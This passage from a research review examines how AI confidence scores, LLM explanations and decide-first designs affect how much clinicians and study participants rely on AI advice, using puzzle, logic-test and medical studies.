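A percentage is shorter than an argument and may be less persuasive when the AI is wrong. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the two outside medicine in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They randomly assigned 100 people to five groups of 20, four of which had help from an AI. Each person tried to identify the missing panel in ten visual pattern puzzles. The AI was right about six and wrong about four.

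When the AI was wrong, people who saw its probability for each option found the right answer 37.5% of the time (30 of 80 decisions), compared with 16.2% (13 of 80) for people who saw an LLM's explanation. But the differences between the four AI groups were not statistically significant, either in error recovery (p = 0.055) or in overall accuracy. The probability and explanation groups also received help from different models, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot.

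When the researchers then tested 80 people on logic questions from the US law school admission test, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time, the result was reversed.

| Display, logic questions | Right advice followed | Right answer despite wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
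| Answer and LLM's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the LLM's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones, and their advantage in accuracy was statistically significant. (The paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and error recovery, so one may be a mistake.) People still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

Readers can check an argument about a logic question using only the question itself, but a fluent description of a visual pattern is harder to verify. If that explains the reversal, written reasons should help clinicians more when they choose a drug based on a guideline than when they interpret a scan. However, the explanations for the logic questions also came from a newer model, ChatGPT-5 instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the task may not be the only cause.

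Evidence from medicine is mixed too. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research in which AI support with confidence scores improved diagnoses more than AI support without them. In the breast-imaging experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues, adding probabilities to a label made almost no difference to clinicians' accuracy. When the medical students in Wuhan saw percentages, they did somewhat better after wrong advice but slightly worse after right advice.

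A confidence figure is quick to read, but it is useful only if it is well calibrated. *AI, Take the Wheel* notes that modern neural networks often give high confidence to wrong predictions. A doctor who learns to relax whenever the figure is above 90% would be least careful with some of the worst errors.

### Making the clinician decide first

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into those that show people how reliable the AI is and those that encourage them to weigh the evidence themselves. An example of the second kind is hiding the AI's answer until the clinician has recorded a diagnosis.

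Related designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make people engage with an explanation before they decide. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites an experiment in which these reduced over-reliance. Evidence from studies of clinicians gives less support. Xu, Hu and colleagues varied the order with primary care physicians and found no detectable difference in their final accuracy.

Deciding first can also make people cling to their own answer. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer and finally its explanation.

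| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Participants left a lot of the AI's help unused, even though the researchers had told them it was right about 76% of the time. Each extra point on the scale of initial confidence lowered their odds of adopting a conflicting answer by about 42%. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer from the start, so it can't show how much of the missed help was due to participants deciding before they saw it. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues also gave a rating before seeing the advice and made little use of correct advice.

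If recording a first diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice takes 20 seconds, a radiologist who reads 100 scans a day spends more than half an hour on it. The delay could be dangerous in an emergency. A hospital could save time by asking for a first diagnosis in only a random sample of cases. It would then have a record of how often doctors abandon a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's advice, which it cannot obtain if they always see the advice first.

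### Explaining only confident advice

If explanations help when advice is right and do harm when it is wrong, a system could show them only when its confidence is high. The results from the students in Wuhan allow a rough estimate of the benefit. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong.

Suppose an AI advises on 100 patients. It is confident about 60 of them and right in 54 of those cases, and unsure about the other 40 and right in 16. If it explains all its advice, the explanations raise average accuracy by 4.4 points when the advice is right and lower it by 1.5 when the advice is wrong, for a net gain of 2.9. If it explains only the confident advice, they add 3.4 points and subtract 0.3, for a net gain of 3.1. Explaining only confident advice therefore hardly changes average accuracy, but it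 prevents most of the harm from explaining wrong advice while losing some of the benefit of explaining right advice. This assumes that explanations have the same effect at every level of confidence, which nobody appears to have tested on clinicians.

The design has other weaknesses. It would still add a persuasive argument to wrong advice when the system's confidence is high. Clinicians would also lose explanations in difficult cases, where the intensive care staff interviewed in Australia valued them most. And hiding the explanation leaves the advice on the screen, when the advice alone caused about three-quarters of the loss among students who had started with the right answer. When confidence is low, it might be better to withhold the advice as well.

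A more radical version would let the software decide whenever it is confident. Cohen and colleagues estimated the effect using the answers from the group that saw probabilities. Their rule accepted the AI's answer if its two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%. All the gain came from accepting more of the AI's right answers (95.0% instead of 75.8%), while the share of its errors that people corrected fell from 37.5% to 31.2%. In a hospital, this rule would remove the clinician from decisions where the AI is confident. Even Blackman and Veerapen, who see no need for explanations when a clinician decides, reject unexplained AI that acts alone.
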